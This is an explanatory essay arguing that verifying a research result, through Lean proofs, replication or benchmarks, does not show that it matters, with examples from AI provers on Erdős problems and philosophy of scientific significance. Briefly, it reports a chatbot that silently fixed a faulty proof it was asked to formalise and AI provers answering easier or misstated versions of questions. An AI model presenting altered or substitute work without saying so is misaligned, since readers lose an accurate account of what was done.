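# Why verifying a research result does not show that it matters

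## What is checked when a research result is verified

Verifying a research result means checking that it is correct, which is to say that its stated claim is true or that the evidence properly supports it. A program can check a proof line by line, a second laboratory can repeat an experiment, and anyone with the data can re-run the code. Significance is how much a result matters to the questions, decisions or understanding that research exists to serve, and a result can be correct but have almost no significance.

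In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) had an AI agent prove that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. (The expression is the product of three consecutive whole numbers, one of which must be a multiple of 3 and at least one of which must be even.) The agent wrote a short proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments, and the proof passed. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on a large collection of problems that Google DeepMind and outside contributors have written out in Lean, includes another theorem whose proof passed. This theorem is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which held that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant of its derivatives is a nonzero constant.

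Lean ran the same check on both results. Nobody needed the first theorem, which served only to demonstrate some software, but algebraists had wanted an answer to the second question for decades.

### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant that takes in a statement and a proof, both written in a formal language. Most of the definitions come from a shared library called Mathlib. People rarely write the proof out in full. They use tactics, small programs that assemble the steps, and each tactic produces a proof term, a complete expression in Lean's core logic. A small program called the kernel then checks the term and does nothing else. According to the Lean reference manual, a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the whole because the kernel still checks whatever the tactic produced.

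When the proof assistant Lean accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the definitions and the axioms. Lean has three standard axioms, and a user can print the axioms that any theorem depends on. If the printed list includes an entry for "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, part of the proof is missing.

The Lean manual recommends a stricter routine for proofs from untrusted sources. A person writes the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, confirms that it proves the trusted statement, and replays it through the kernel, an independently written checker, or both. The manual mentions "unaligned AI" as one case for this routine and treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious by default. It lists human error in the trusted statement among the remaining risks.

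### Experiments, code and benchmarks

Empirical results can't be checked by a proof assistant's kernel, and the checks they do get are weaker and more varied. The best recent figures come from SCORE, a project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its 865 researchers examined social-science papers published from 2009 to 2018, and the New York Times (2026) summarised their findings.

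The narrowest check is to re-run the original code on the original data. A pass shows that the code and data produce the published numbers, but not that the data or the method was any good. The SCORE team did this for 143 papers; about 9 percent came out completely different and another 14 percent only roughly the same. Reanalysis keeps the data but lets other experts choose the method, so a pass shows that the finding does not depend on one team's choices. At least five teams each reanalyzed the data for 100 papers, and all five got roughly the original result in only about 57 percent of the trials. Replication tests the same question on new data. The SCORE team tried to replicate 164 studies, and about half held up.

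A successful replication shows that the finding recurs, but not that the original explanation is correct or that the finding would recur among other people. A failed replication can be hard to interpret. In 2026 a new team dated Monte Verde, an ancient hunting camp in Chile, to between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original excavators had dated it to about 14,500 years ago. They dispute the new date, and software can't settle the disagreement as it can check a formal proof.

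A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and a high score shows only that a system's answers satisfied that rule on those problems. Eigner and colleagues point to a standard programming benchmark whose test suites researchers later made more thorough. A substantial share of the programs that had counted as correct because they passed the old tests then failed the new ones.

### A correct proof of the easier question

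Eigner and colleagues describe verification using three objects: the claim in the author's paper, the artefact that the tool runs, and the tool's verdict. If the tool is sound, its verdict on the artefact is reliable, but the tool does not guarantee that the artefact matches the claim.

The clearest case is a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns sets of whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to 1 or more. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Erdős asked whether, for every such set, all sufficiently large whole numbers can be written as sums of powers of its members, using each power of each member at most once.

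Much depends on whether 1 counts as a power, since it equals 3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰. If it does, 17 is 16 + 1, but otherwise no permitted sum gives 17. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page of the Lean collection, states the two versions as separate theorems, one that allows every power from d⁰ upwards and one that starts at some higher exponent.

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved the version with the ones, and Lean accepted the proof. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether this was a big deal. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website of Erdős problems, replied that the proof was correct but settled the easier of two versions. The original 1996 paper had posed the harder one, which the AI proof did not appear to address. Erdős had put the easier version into two fairly obscure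 problem collections in 1997, and Bloom speculated that he had miswritten it there. So the Lean statement matched something Erdős wrote but possibly not what he meant, and inspecting the proof could not have revealed this.

Such slips are common. *Formal Conjectures* calls a formal statement that fails to capture the intended one a "misformalization", and its contributors have fixed 291 of them. Some came from errors in the Lean code, and others from an original question that left out a condition any specialist would take for granted. DeepMind regularly runs its automated provers over the whole collection, and when people review the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find faulty statements.

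The written argument can also differ from the formal one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to put into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the cubic as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the cubic equals 1. The chatbot corrected the factors and returned a proof that passed. In the Lean code behind OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, they found a lemma that needs five extra derivatives where the written paper gives the number as four, though they do not dispute the theorem.

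Formal verification is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but a reader who wants to learn the method or borrow a lemma may be relying on written text that nobody has checked. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) already had a complete Lean proof when its authors noticed a gap in ChatGPT's written draft. Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with a working one in the Lean proof, and the authors had to translate the code back into ordinary mathematics to find out what it had done.

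### Correctness, novelty, significance, coverage

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes a December 2025 test of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind mathematics agent, on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open. The agent's own verifier passed 212 answers, and human mathematicians were able to mark 200 of them as right or wrong. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős intended, while the other 50 answered a different reading of it, often a trivial one.

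The next check was whether each result was novel, meaning that nobody had established it before. For 8 of the 13 problems, a solution already existed. Aletheia had solved Problem 1089, for instance, but an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered it, apparently without its authors noticing. The team spent longer searching the literature and working out what each question had meant than checking the mathematics.

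Five seemingly new solutions remained, and the team's experts judged that none of them would make a research paper on its own. The team thought one, to Problem 1051, was of mild wider interest, and it did lead to a paper that generalised it. These results are correct and apparently novel but of little significance. A result can also matter without being novel. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, repeated a published AI experiment and could not match its results. A journal rejected her report for lack of novelty, although anyone building on the original experiment would have had good reason to read it.

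Coverage is the extent to which a whole body of results answers all the questions that matter. When Feng and colleagues wrote, Bloom's website listed 1,179 problems, of which 483, or 41 percent, were classed as solved. That percentage would measure coverage only if the list held the questions that matter, and Bloom expects many of its problems to prove easy or unimportant. The thread that Nguyễn started contains a better illustration. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, asserts that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, pointed out that Mathlib defined elliptic curves but neither of the two quantities. Lean users could have kept proving theorems for years without working on the conjecture, because they could not yet state it using the library.

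A result can be statistically significant without being important. Researchers call a result statistically significant when data at least as extreme would turn up rarely, usually less than 5 percent of the time, if there were no real effect. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by a tenth of a millimetre of mercury, in a population where readings vary with a standard deviation of 15. A trial with a million patients in each arm would almost certainly detect the difference, with a p-value far below 0.05, but no doctor would prescribe the drug for so small an effect.

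People can choose significant questions first and then check the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark this way in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom picked its 68 problems by hand from 652 open ones, and Lean scores the answers. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, quotes him as requiring that a human solution be worthy of a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 3 percent. If a model solves one of these problems, Lean will verify that the answer is correct, but the reason to care about it will be Bloom's judgement.

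### Trusting the check instead of the AI

An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out research tasks, from running experiments or proving theorems up to choosing its own questions. Most existing ones are near the lower end of that range. *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026) describes a run of AxiomProver, which received a description of an open problem and a one-line instruction to state and prove it in Lean. It returned the formal statement and the proof in separate files. Humans had picked the problem, partly because they thought it was within reach of Mathlib.

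A verifiable reward, in training or in a career, depends on passing a check that someone can apply mechanically or with little effort. DeepMind used such rewards to train AlphaProof, the prover that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) describe how DeepMind translated a million informal problems into Lean so that the system could learn by trial and error. They contrast this with training on human feedback, where people reward answers that look right to them.

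Verification is attractive because finding a proof and checking it are separate jobs. If the checker is sound, a careless or even hostile finder can make a check fail but cannot make a false statement pass, so nobody has to understand the AI or trust its motives. *Unit fractions with semiprime denominators* (2026) presents a proof that was formalised in Lean because AI had helped to develop it. Interest in verification also comes from the volume of new work, now that OpenAI has released more than 700 mathematics manuscripts at once, and from the hope of handing AI safety research itself to AI systems. Cornelio and colleagues want verification to be the cornerstone of AI-assisted discovery in general, though they concede that the natural sciences have no agreed axioms for something like Lean to work from.

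Only 6.5 percent of Aletheia's 200 gradable answers were meaningfully correct. A Lean check could have caught the 137 flawed answers, but the other 50 failures were correct answers to the wrong question and would have passed. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a system for translating research papers into Lean, cites the 6.5 percent finding and claims that a complete Lean proof closes that gap, but it would close only most of it.

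Research fields have so far judged whether a correct result was worth having by means other than verification, mainly peer review and citation counts. How well have those means worked, and what will automated researchers produce if they are rewarded only for results that pass verification?

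## What makes a result matter, and the criteria fields have used

Knowing what makes a result worth having helps us judge how well peer review or citation counts pick out such results. Scientists and philosophers have argued about the question for more than a century, usually starting from the fact that there are far more truths than anyone could use.

### Poincaré and the choice of facts

Henri Poincaré, the French mathematician and physicist, began *Science and Method* (1908) by responding to Leo Tolstoy. Tolstoy had argued that because nobody can learn every fact, scientists should choose what to study by its moral usefulness instead of counting ladybugs. Poincaré agreed that counting ladybugs was not worth doing, but he thought that people who worked only on what was immediately useful would leave their successors nothing to build on. He pointed out that nobody would have had the telegraph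 if eighteenth-century scientists had ignored electricity as a mere curiosity.

Poincaré preferred facts that scientists can use many times. In a world with 60 billion chemical elements, all equally common, almost every pebble would consist of something new, and nothing learned from one pebble would help with the next. Science is possible because the real world repeats itself, so he thought scientists should begin with simple facts, which are likely to recur. Once they have a firm rule, more confirmations teach them nothing, and they should look where the rule is most likely to fail. He compared this to plotting a curve by finding one end, then the other, and then the middle.

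Monte Verde, the Chilean hunting camp whose age archaeologists are disputing, is a fair test of Poincaré's advice. The age of one camp is a very particular fact, but archaeologists had long believed that the first Americans were the Clovis people, who lived about 13,000 years ago. A camp 14,500 years old would contradict that belief. Another Clovis camp of the expected age would have mattered far less, as his advice implies.

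His ladybug example is harder to defend. He dismissed counting ladybugs because their numbers vary capriciously. But after the harlequin ladybird, an Asian species, spread through Britain in the 2000s, ecologists used volunteers' records to show that native species were declining. Ladybird numbers still varied capriciously, but people now had a question that the counts could answer.

The surplus of truths is worse in mathematics, because mathematicians can make new ones at will by combining what they already have. Poincaré thought an isolated combination was worthless, however much work went into it, until somebody noticed that it belonged with others under a common law. He believed that mathematicians find the fruitful combinations through a sense of beauty. He also noticed that when one of his sudden ideas turned out to be false, it would usually have been elegant if true. By his own account,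 then, his sense of beauty sometimes led him to promising ideas that were false, so he had to check separately whether they were correct.

### Hardy on serious theorems

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the number theorist G. H. Hardy used the word "serious" for mathematics that matters. He considered chess problems genuine mathematics, often ingenious but trivial. A serious theorem, he wrote, connects significant ideas, which are ideas with natural and illuminating links to many other mathematical ideas. He thought a significant idea needed generality and depth, but admitted that he could define neither precisely.

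A general idea is used in the proofs of many kinds of theorem, and a general theorem can be extended well beyond its first form. Hardy's example of a theorem that lacks generality is that 8712 (4 × 2178) and 9801 (9 × 1089) are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals, leaving aside palindromes and numbers ending in zero. He said that such facts have no significant generalisation. This one does extend to longer numbers, because any number of 9s can be inserted in the middle. For example, 87912 is 4 × 21978 and 98901 is 9 × 10989. Hardly anyone cares about the longer list either, because it still connects with very little else. Hardy's case therefore depends more on a theorem's connections than on the breadth of its statement.

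Hardy explained depth by picturing mathematical ideas in layers, with irrational numbers below whole numbers. He thought that some questions about an upper layer could be answered only by using ideas from a lower one. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes needs only divisibility, so Hardy called the theorem very important but not very deep. His example of a deep theorem was the prime number theorem, which says that roughly N/ln N primes lie below a large number N. All the proofs he knew relied on the theory of functions of a complex variable, but in 1948 Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found proofs that avoid it. The theorem was no less important afterwards, but the new proofs suggest that depth in Hardy's sense depends partly on which proofs people know. Hardy also distinguished depth from difficulty. He thought that many theorems about whole-number solutions of equations were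 hard to prove but still superficial.

Hardy also insisted that a theorem's consequences are only evidence of its seriousness. Shakespeare influenced the English language far more than the dramatist Thomas Otway did, but in Hardy's view he was the better poet because he wrote better poetry. Hardy thought Euclid's theorem had no practical consequences, since the primes below a billion were enough for any engineer. Since the 1970s, however, engineers have built encryption systems on primes hundreds of digits long. They can find such primes by testing random numbers, because the prime number theorem implies that about one in 690 numbers near 300 digits is prime. Hardy could fairly reply that Euclid's theorem was just as serious in 1940, but his definition doesn't account for its importance to people with no interest in primes.

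### Polanyi and Weinberg on judging science from inside and outside

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, named three marks of merit that scientists reward. A contribution must be plausible, and it must have scientific value, which combines accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge, and the intrinsic interest of its subject. It should also be original, which he measured by how much it would surprise other scientists. Strength in one part of scientific value can make up for weakness in another. Polanyi thought physics makes up for its dull subject matter with accuracy and theoretical scope, while biology makes up for being less exact by studying living things, which are more interesting. The discovery of Neptune was daring and ingenious but had no great importance to the wider system of knowledge.

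Scientists judge plausibility by what they already believe, so a result can be correct and still seem implausible. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments in which hydrogen atoms seemed to pass up to a hundred electron volts of energy to a metal wire. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiment, but none believed it or thought it worth repeating. He concluded that they had missed nothing by ignoring the result. If they had been wrong, though, they would have missed a great discovery. Polanyi accepted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good work, but he thought journals full of trash would be worse.

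No scientist can judge more than a small part of science, but Polanyi argued that each can judge the neighbouring specialties as well as their own. He thought these overlaps link astronomers to medical researchers through a chain of people who each trust the next one's standards. He did not accept outsiders choosing the goals. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were on a BBC radio panel when someone asked what practical use relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The atomic bomb exploded within months. He took this to show that nobody can steer research towards public benefit, because the benefits are unpredictable. This is a good argument about Einstein, who could not have foreseen the bomb when he began, but a weaker one about 1945, because thousands of scientists were already working on a government project to build it and Polanyi and Russell didn't know.

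Governments that pay for science still have to choose what to fund. In *Criteria for scientific choice* (1964, first published 1963), Alvin Weinberg, who ran the American nuclear research centre Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed a scale of values for comparing whole fields. His internal criteria were whether a field was ripe for progress and whether its scientists were competent. Scientists in the field can judge both, but Weinberg thought a field had no claim on public money unless it also did well on external criteria: technological, social and scientific merit. By scientific merit he meant how much a field contributes to neighbouring fields, so a field whose results excited only its own members would score badly on it, however good the results were.

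Weinberg graded five fields. He gave molecular biology an A+ for scientific merit and wanted it to have as much money as it could absorb. He marked high-energy physics down because he saw little bearing on other sciences and none on technology, and because it took up so many talented people. He rated nuclear energy highly because he expected that a fairly modest effort could produce reactors with practically unlimited fuel within 10 or 15 years.

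In *Two open letters*, Weisskopf and Weinberg (1964) debated Weinberg's low rating of high-energy physics. Victor Weisskopf, who then ran CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, accepted all three external criteria and even the definition of scientific merit, but not the rating. Each man's laboratory stood to gain from his view. Molecular biology has since amply justified Weinberg's support for it. But six decades later, reactors of the kind he had in mind supply almost none of the world's electricity. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, whose field supposedly had no bearing on technology, although no finding about particles led him to it.

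The physicist Allan Bromley (2003) proposed a numerical version of this approach in *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?* He had led a national survey that ranked 69 parts of physics, and he later became science adviser to the first President Bush. He suggested scoring research from 1 to 10 on each of six questions and adding up the scores. The questions cover topics including new understanding of the universe, effects on other sciences, new technologies, and contributions to security, prosperity or quality of life. If one project scores 10 for understanding and 1 for quality of life, another scores 1 and 10, and they tie on everything else, they get the same total. Bromley allowed for different weights, which would break the tie, but people have to choose the weights, just as a reviewer has to decide what a significance score on a grant form should reward.

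### Kitcher's graph of questions

The philosopher Philip Kitcher once looked for a single standard of significance that would hold for everyone. According to Longino's *Science and the Common Good*, the main change in his views in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) was that he gave up on such a standard. In that book he compared science to map-making, and Brown's *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science* (2010) spells out the analogy. A subway map distorts distances and leaves out hills, which suits a passenger but would make the map useless to a hiker. No atlas could serve every purpose, and a map that showed everything would have to reproduce the territory itself. Kitcher thought scientists likewise look for the truths that matter to a particular group of people, with their own interests and history.

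Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, considers the obvious ways to define significance without mentioning anyone's interests. Defining a significant truth as one that helps people discover other truths leads to an endless regress, because helping to discover trivia is worth little, so the significance of those other truths must be explained in turn. Counting truths doesn't help, since almost any inquiry could yield infinitely many.

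Hardy and Weinberg both judge work by its connections to other work, which is a problem when the other work doesn't matter either. Mathematicians could build a whole theory of numbers that divide their own reversals, with hundreds of theorems leading to one another, and those connections would not by themselves make the theory worth having. Similarly, a field that helps its neighbours has little merit if the neighbours have none.

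Kitcher set out the connections in what he called a significance graph. Its nodes are questions, claims, techniques and equipment, and an arrow from one node to another means the second inherits significance from the first. Magnus draws a small one for syphilis. The question of how to maintain human health is at the top. Arrows lead from it to the questions of what causes syphilis and how to treat it, and from those to the question of how cases vary with climate and season. Before anyone knew the cause, doctors studied climate and season in the hope of a clue. Once researchers had found the bacterium, the arrows to the question about climate and season disappeared, and that question stopped mattering, although any correct figures on it remained correct.

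The significance that questions inherit often originates in a practical need. For the rest, Kitcher appealed to natural curiosity about such things as how living things grow or what the past was like. Magnus gives the example of dinosaurs, which a child can be curious about without having any practical use for the answers. Dinosaur research would struggle to score well on Weinberg's external criteria, but on Kitcher's account curiosity is enough to justify it.

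Brown thinks curiosity is too weak to account for the significance of so much science. He doubts that people agree on what is interesting, or that every question at the frontier of research gets its importance from a broad question that everyone finds natural. Kitcher replied that people already distinguish healthy curiosity from an obsession with trifles. But making that distinction requires already knowing which things are trifles, which is what the account was meant to explain. Brown instead draws on the American philosopher John Dewey and looks for significance in the concrete situations that give rise to a problem.

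A significance graph also leaves out how much each question matters, and different people may start from different questions. So Kitcher imagined an ideal deliberation in which members of a community would learn about one another's preferences and agree on priorities. Experts would work out which projects could serve those priorities, and the members would vote on a research agenda. After the research, they would decide how to use the results. Kitcher proposed judging real arrangements by whether they would fund the same work, not actually holding the deliberation. A scientist who reviewed the book for American Scientist thought the idea would appeal most to people who had never tried to explain science to non-scientists. The reviewer added that democracy already influences the agenda, as seen in the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which is many times that of the National Science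 Foundation.

### Whether the subject matter or the people decide

Hardy, Poincaré and Polanyi all bring human minds or tastes into their accounts of what makes a result matter. Hardy's account is the furthest from Kitcher's. He thought that mathematicians discover a reality outside themselves, in which 317 is prime whatever anyone thinks, and that a theorem's seriousness lies in its content. But he also defined significant ideas as those with illuminating connections, and a connection has to be illuminating to someone. Poincaré wanted facts that save thought because scientists cannot hold every fact in their heads; a mind with unlimited memory would have less use for general laws. Polanyi considered animals more interesting than atoms, a ranking that reflects human tastes as well as the animals themselves.

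But Kitcher could not draw his arrows between questions wherever he liked. Whether seasonal records would help anyone find the cause of syphilis was a matter of fact, and the doctors who hoped they would could be wrong. Both sides can treat the connections between questions as something experts get right or wrong, so they disagree only about the questions at the top. If a taxpayer finds particle physics dull, no experiment will show that she has made a mistake, and Hardy's trained mathematician can offer her no better evidence than his own sense of what is serious.

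Kitcher's view seems stronger for judging research that other people pay for or depend on. It explains how a result can gain or lose significance without itself changing, as the ladybird counts and the syphilis records did. Hardy's view is still a fair description of how mathematicians rank theorems among themselves. The result about 8712 and 9801 is unimportant on any of these accounts.

### Publishing the questions first

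Researchers have mostly decided what matters in their fields without agreement among philosophers. One old method is for somebody with good judgement to publish a list of problems, which settles what matters before anyone has an answer. David Hilbert presented ten problems in Paris in 1900 and then published a list of 23. Max Dehn solved the third within the year, showing that one cannot always cut up a solid with flat faces and reassemble it into another of the same volume. The tenth asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. Mathematicians first had to work out exactly what a procedure is, which turned out to matter well beyond Hilbert's question.

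In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. A claimed solution must be published, withstand two years of scrutiny and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. These requirements test whether the solution is correct, since the institute had already decided that the problems were important. Solving a listed problem has also tended to show that the solver had a new idea, though that may not hold for an AI system.

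A list can only contain questions that somebody has thought of. Hilbert's list of 1900 could not include the conjecture that Poincaré posed in 1904, and Grigori Perelman won the first Millennium prize in 2010 for proving it. Lists can also become outdated. Bromley reports that American astronomers ranked their big projects once a decade and that the government followed the order fairly closely for some 40 years. After that success, the astronomers became reluctant to change the order, which left little room for surprises such as the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating.

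In 1945 British officials worried that universities were following fashion, so they asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to name neglected subjects and so improve the coverage of research as a whole. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. The Society eventually recommended seven new schools of research to the universities, with almost no effect. One was for analytical chemistry, but nobody mentioned it to Polanyi, who was a professor of chemistry at Manchester. He concluded that a central body cannot do better than universities that hire the best people. But he had opposed the plan from the start, and because the universities ignored the list, nobody learned whether those subjects had deserved more attention.

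### Which clinical questions are worth a trial

Medicine has an advantage here because most people agree on what clinical research is for. Medical students learn to check a proposed research question against the FINER criteria, which come from *Designing Clinical Research*, a textbook by Stephen Hulley and colleagues: the question should be feasible, interesting, novel, ethical and relevant. Researchers who use the criteria have to think about the question before they collect data, but they must still decide what is interesting and relevant, and to whom.

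For some questions, clinical researchers can set a numerical threshold for relevance. The minimal clinically important difference is the smallest change in a symptom score that patients themselves would consider worthwhile. To estimate it, researchers usually record patients' scores before and after treatment and ask whether they feel the same, a little better or much better. The threshold is then the average change among those who feel a little better. On a 100-point pain scale, published estimates commonly fall between about 10 and 20 points, depending on the condition, the method and patients' initial pain.

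Suppose a trial gives a new painkiller to 10,000 patients and a placebo to another 10,000. Pain scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the treated group ends up 1 point better on average. The standard error of the difference is 20 × √(2/10,000), or about 0.28 points. Dividing 1 by 0.28 gives a z-score of about 3.5, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0004. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 points.

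The finding should also replicate. If the true difference is 1 point, a second trial of the same size would have about a 94 percent chance of reaching statistical significance. Yet even the top of the confidence interval is far below the smallest difference patients notice, so better evidence would make it more certain that the average benefit is too small to matter.

Suppose another trial has 20 patients in each group, and the treated patients do 12 points better on average. The standard error is about 6.3 points, z is 1.9 and p is about 0.06, just missing the usual 0.05 threshold. The 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 24 points. This evidence is too weak to justify prescribing the drug, but it makes the drug a much better candidate for another trial than the one with the very low p-value.

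A small average improvement can include a large benefit to a few patients. If one patient in 20 improved by 20 points and the others not at all, the average would also be 1 point, but the drug would matter a great deal to those few who improved. Trialists can check for this by reporting how many patients in each group passed the threshold. The threshold also suits pain better than blood pressure, which people can't feel. A modest average fall in blood pressure across a whole country might prevent many strokes without anyone noticing a change.

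This tells researchers whether a result about pain is big enough to matter, but not whether pain is what patients most wanted studied. Since 2004 the James Lind Alliance, a British body, has organised priority-setting partnerships to ask them. Each partnership covers one condition or area of care and brings together patients, carers and clinicians. They collect questions through a survey, and staff merge duplicates and remove questions that research has already answered. A second survey shortens the list, and a final workshop agrees on a top ten. Drug companies have no vote, nor do researchers unless they have experience of the condition as a patient, carer or clinician.

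This is about as close as any field has come to the first stage of Kitcher's deliberation. The participants supply the questions at the top of the graph, and researchers still have to work out which studies would answer them. One weakness is that volunteers may not be typical of people with the condition. Another is that they can ask for a better treatment but not for a discovery nobody has imagined. Polanyi's warning about unpredictable benefits has some force for such discoveries, but much less for a question such as which of two existing treatments works better.

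John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist known for arguing that most published research findings are false, asked in *Why Most Clinical Research Is Not Useful* (2016) whether a study's findings, if true, could make a difference to health. He argued that a useful study addresses a real health problem, builds on a review of what is already known, and is large and well designed enough to be informative whatever the result. It also reflects ordinary medical practice, measures outcomes that patients care about, and is feasible, worth the money, and transparent enough for others to check its data and methods.

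Only the last of these eight features is mainly about verification. Ioannidis judged that very few studies, even in the leading medical journals, had most or all of them, and he blamed how researchers design studies more than what they find. This is hopeful in one respect, because a funder can read a study's design before paying for the study. However, his paper is an essay rather than a new survey, and how many of the eight features a study needs is debatable. He also limited his argument to clinical research, accepting that blue-sky research is hard to judge by its practical effects.

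### Prizes in hindsight

A prize committee can judge blue-sky research by waiting to see what comes of it. Alfred Nobel asked in his will for prizes to reward benefits conferred during the preceding year, but the scientific committees usually wait much longer. In 1911 the American pathologist Peyton Rous reported that he could pass a tumour from one chicken to another using a cell-free extract, which suggested that a virus was the cause. He received his Nobel Prize in 1966, after biologists had found other viruses that cause tumours and a field had grown from his work.

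Judgments made in hindsight can also be wrong. Johannes Fibiger, a Danish pathologist, won the 1926 Nobel Prize for reporting that a parasitic worm caused stomach cancer in rats, but later researchers concluded that it didn't. A correct result that nobody follows up may never look important enough to win a prize. And a prize committee can wait 55 years to judge a result, while a funder in 1911 would have had to judge Rous's work at once, from his chicken experiments alone.

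## The argument that verification cannot establish significance

A funder judging Peyton Rous's chicken experiments in 1911 could have paid a second laboratory to repeat them. If the repeat had worked, she would have known that his result was correct, but not how much it would come to matter. The general argument starts from two premises and draws two conclusions:

1. Verification examines a claim, the support for it, and whether that support is good enough.
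2. The significance of a result depends on how the claim relates to other questions, to people's aims and to later uses.
3. Two results can therefore pass the same check and differ in significance.
4. So passing the check does not settle how significant a result is.

A single pair of results is enough to make the argument. If passing a check settled a result's significance, any two results that passed the same check would be equally significant. Lean accepted both the proof that 6 divides n³ − n and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but mathematicians do not consider them equally significant. Such pairs are easy to find because a person can check every line of a proof without asking what else the theorem bears on.

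Because the two theorems differ in content, a program that examined their statements closely might learn to tell the important one from the other, but it would be testing for something besides correctness. Significance also depends on more than content. The seasonal figures on syphilis lost their significance without changing, and no check that looks only at a claim and its support can detect that kind of loss.

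In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished two assumptions behind all scientific work. The first is that the rules of logic and method are valid, which he considered the less troublesome assumption. The second is that the results are "worth being known", which he said no scientific method could prove. Medicine, for example, assumes that doctors should preserve life and reduce suffering, and medical research can show them how to do this but cannot prove that they should.

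Weber thought that no science could prove the worth of its results to someone who rejected its aims. The conclusion in step 4 is weaker. It is only that checking whether a result is correct does not establish its significance, which leaves open whether something else could, such as an expert's judgement, a survey of patients or thirty years of watching what people do with the result. People often claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Given step 4, this may be true of correctness without being true of significance.

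Passing a check can be evidence that a result is significant, because a false result is usually worth less than a true one, but it does not settle the question. Of Aletheia's 200 gradable answers to Erdős problems, 63 were technically correct, and only one of those was both apparently new and of some wider interest. Discarding the flawed answers roughly tripled a reader's chance of picking that one at random, but only from 0.5 percent to 1.6 percent.

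### What a safety test is worth

Decision theorists measure the worth of an answer by the difference it makes to somebody's choice. The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision after learning the answer instead of before:

value of information = expected payoff from choosing the best action after each possible answer − expected payoff from the best action chosen without the answer

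Suppose a company has to decide whether to deploy an AI system. Deploying it is worth 10 if the system is safe and −50 if it is not, and holding it back is worth 0. The company's engineers think there is a 0.9 probability that the system is safe. The expected value of deploying it without testing is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This is greater than 0, so without a test the company should deploy.

Now suppose a perfect test is available. Nine times in ten it will show that the system is safe, and the company will deploy the system and gain 10. Otherwise the company will hold the system back and get 0. The expected payoff with the test is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the company should pay up to 9 − 4 = 5 for it.

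If the company has already signed a contract that forces it to deploy, the test is worth nothing. Its report would be just as correct and would contain the same words, but nobody could act on it. Other changes in the company's situation alter the value too:

| Situation | Expected payoff without the test | Expected payoff with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 4 | 9 | 5 |
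| An unsafe deployment costs 5, not 50 | 8.5 | 9 | 0.5 |
| An unsafe deployment costs 200 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| The engineers are already 99.9 percent sure of safety | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.05 |
| The company must deploy whatever the test shows | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When an unsafe deployment costs 200, deploying without testing has an expected payoff of −11, so the company would not do it. The test is then worth 9 because it gives the company a chance to use a product it would otherwise have abandoned.

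Checking the test would not tell an auditor which row of the table the company was in, but it could still be valuable. Suppose the test always passes safe systems but, because of a bug, misses half of the unsafe ones. The company would then deploy an unsafe system 5 percent of the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 6.5. The faulty test is worth 2.5, and finding and fixing the bug would add another 2.5. For the company that must deploy regardless, fixing the bug is worth nothing. Correctness therefore adds value only where the result could be useful.

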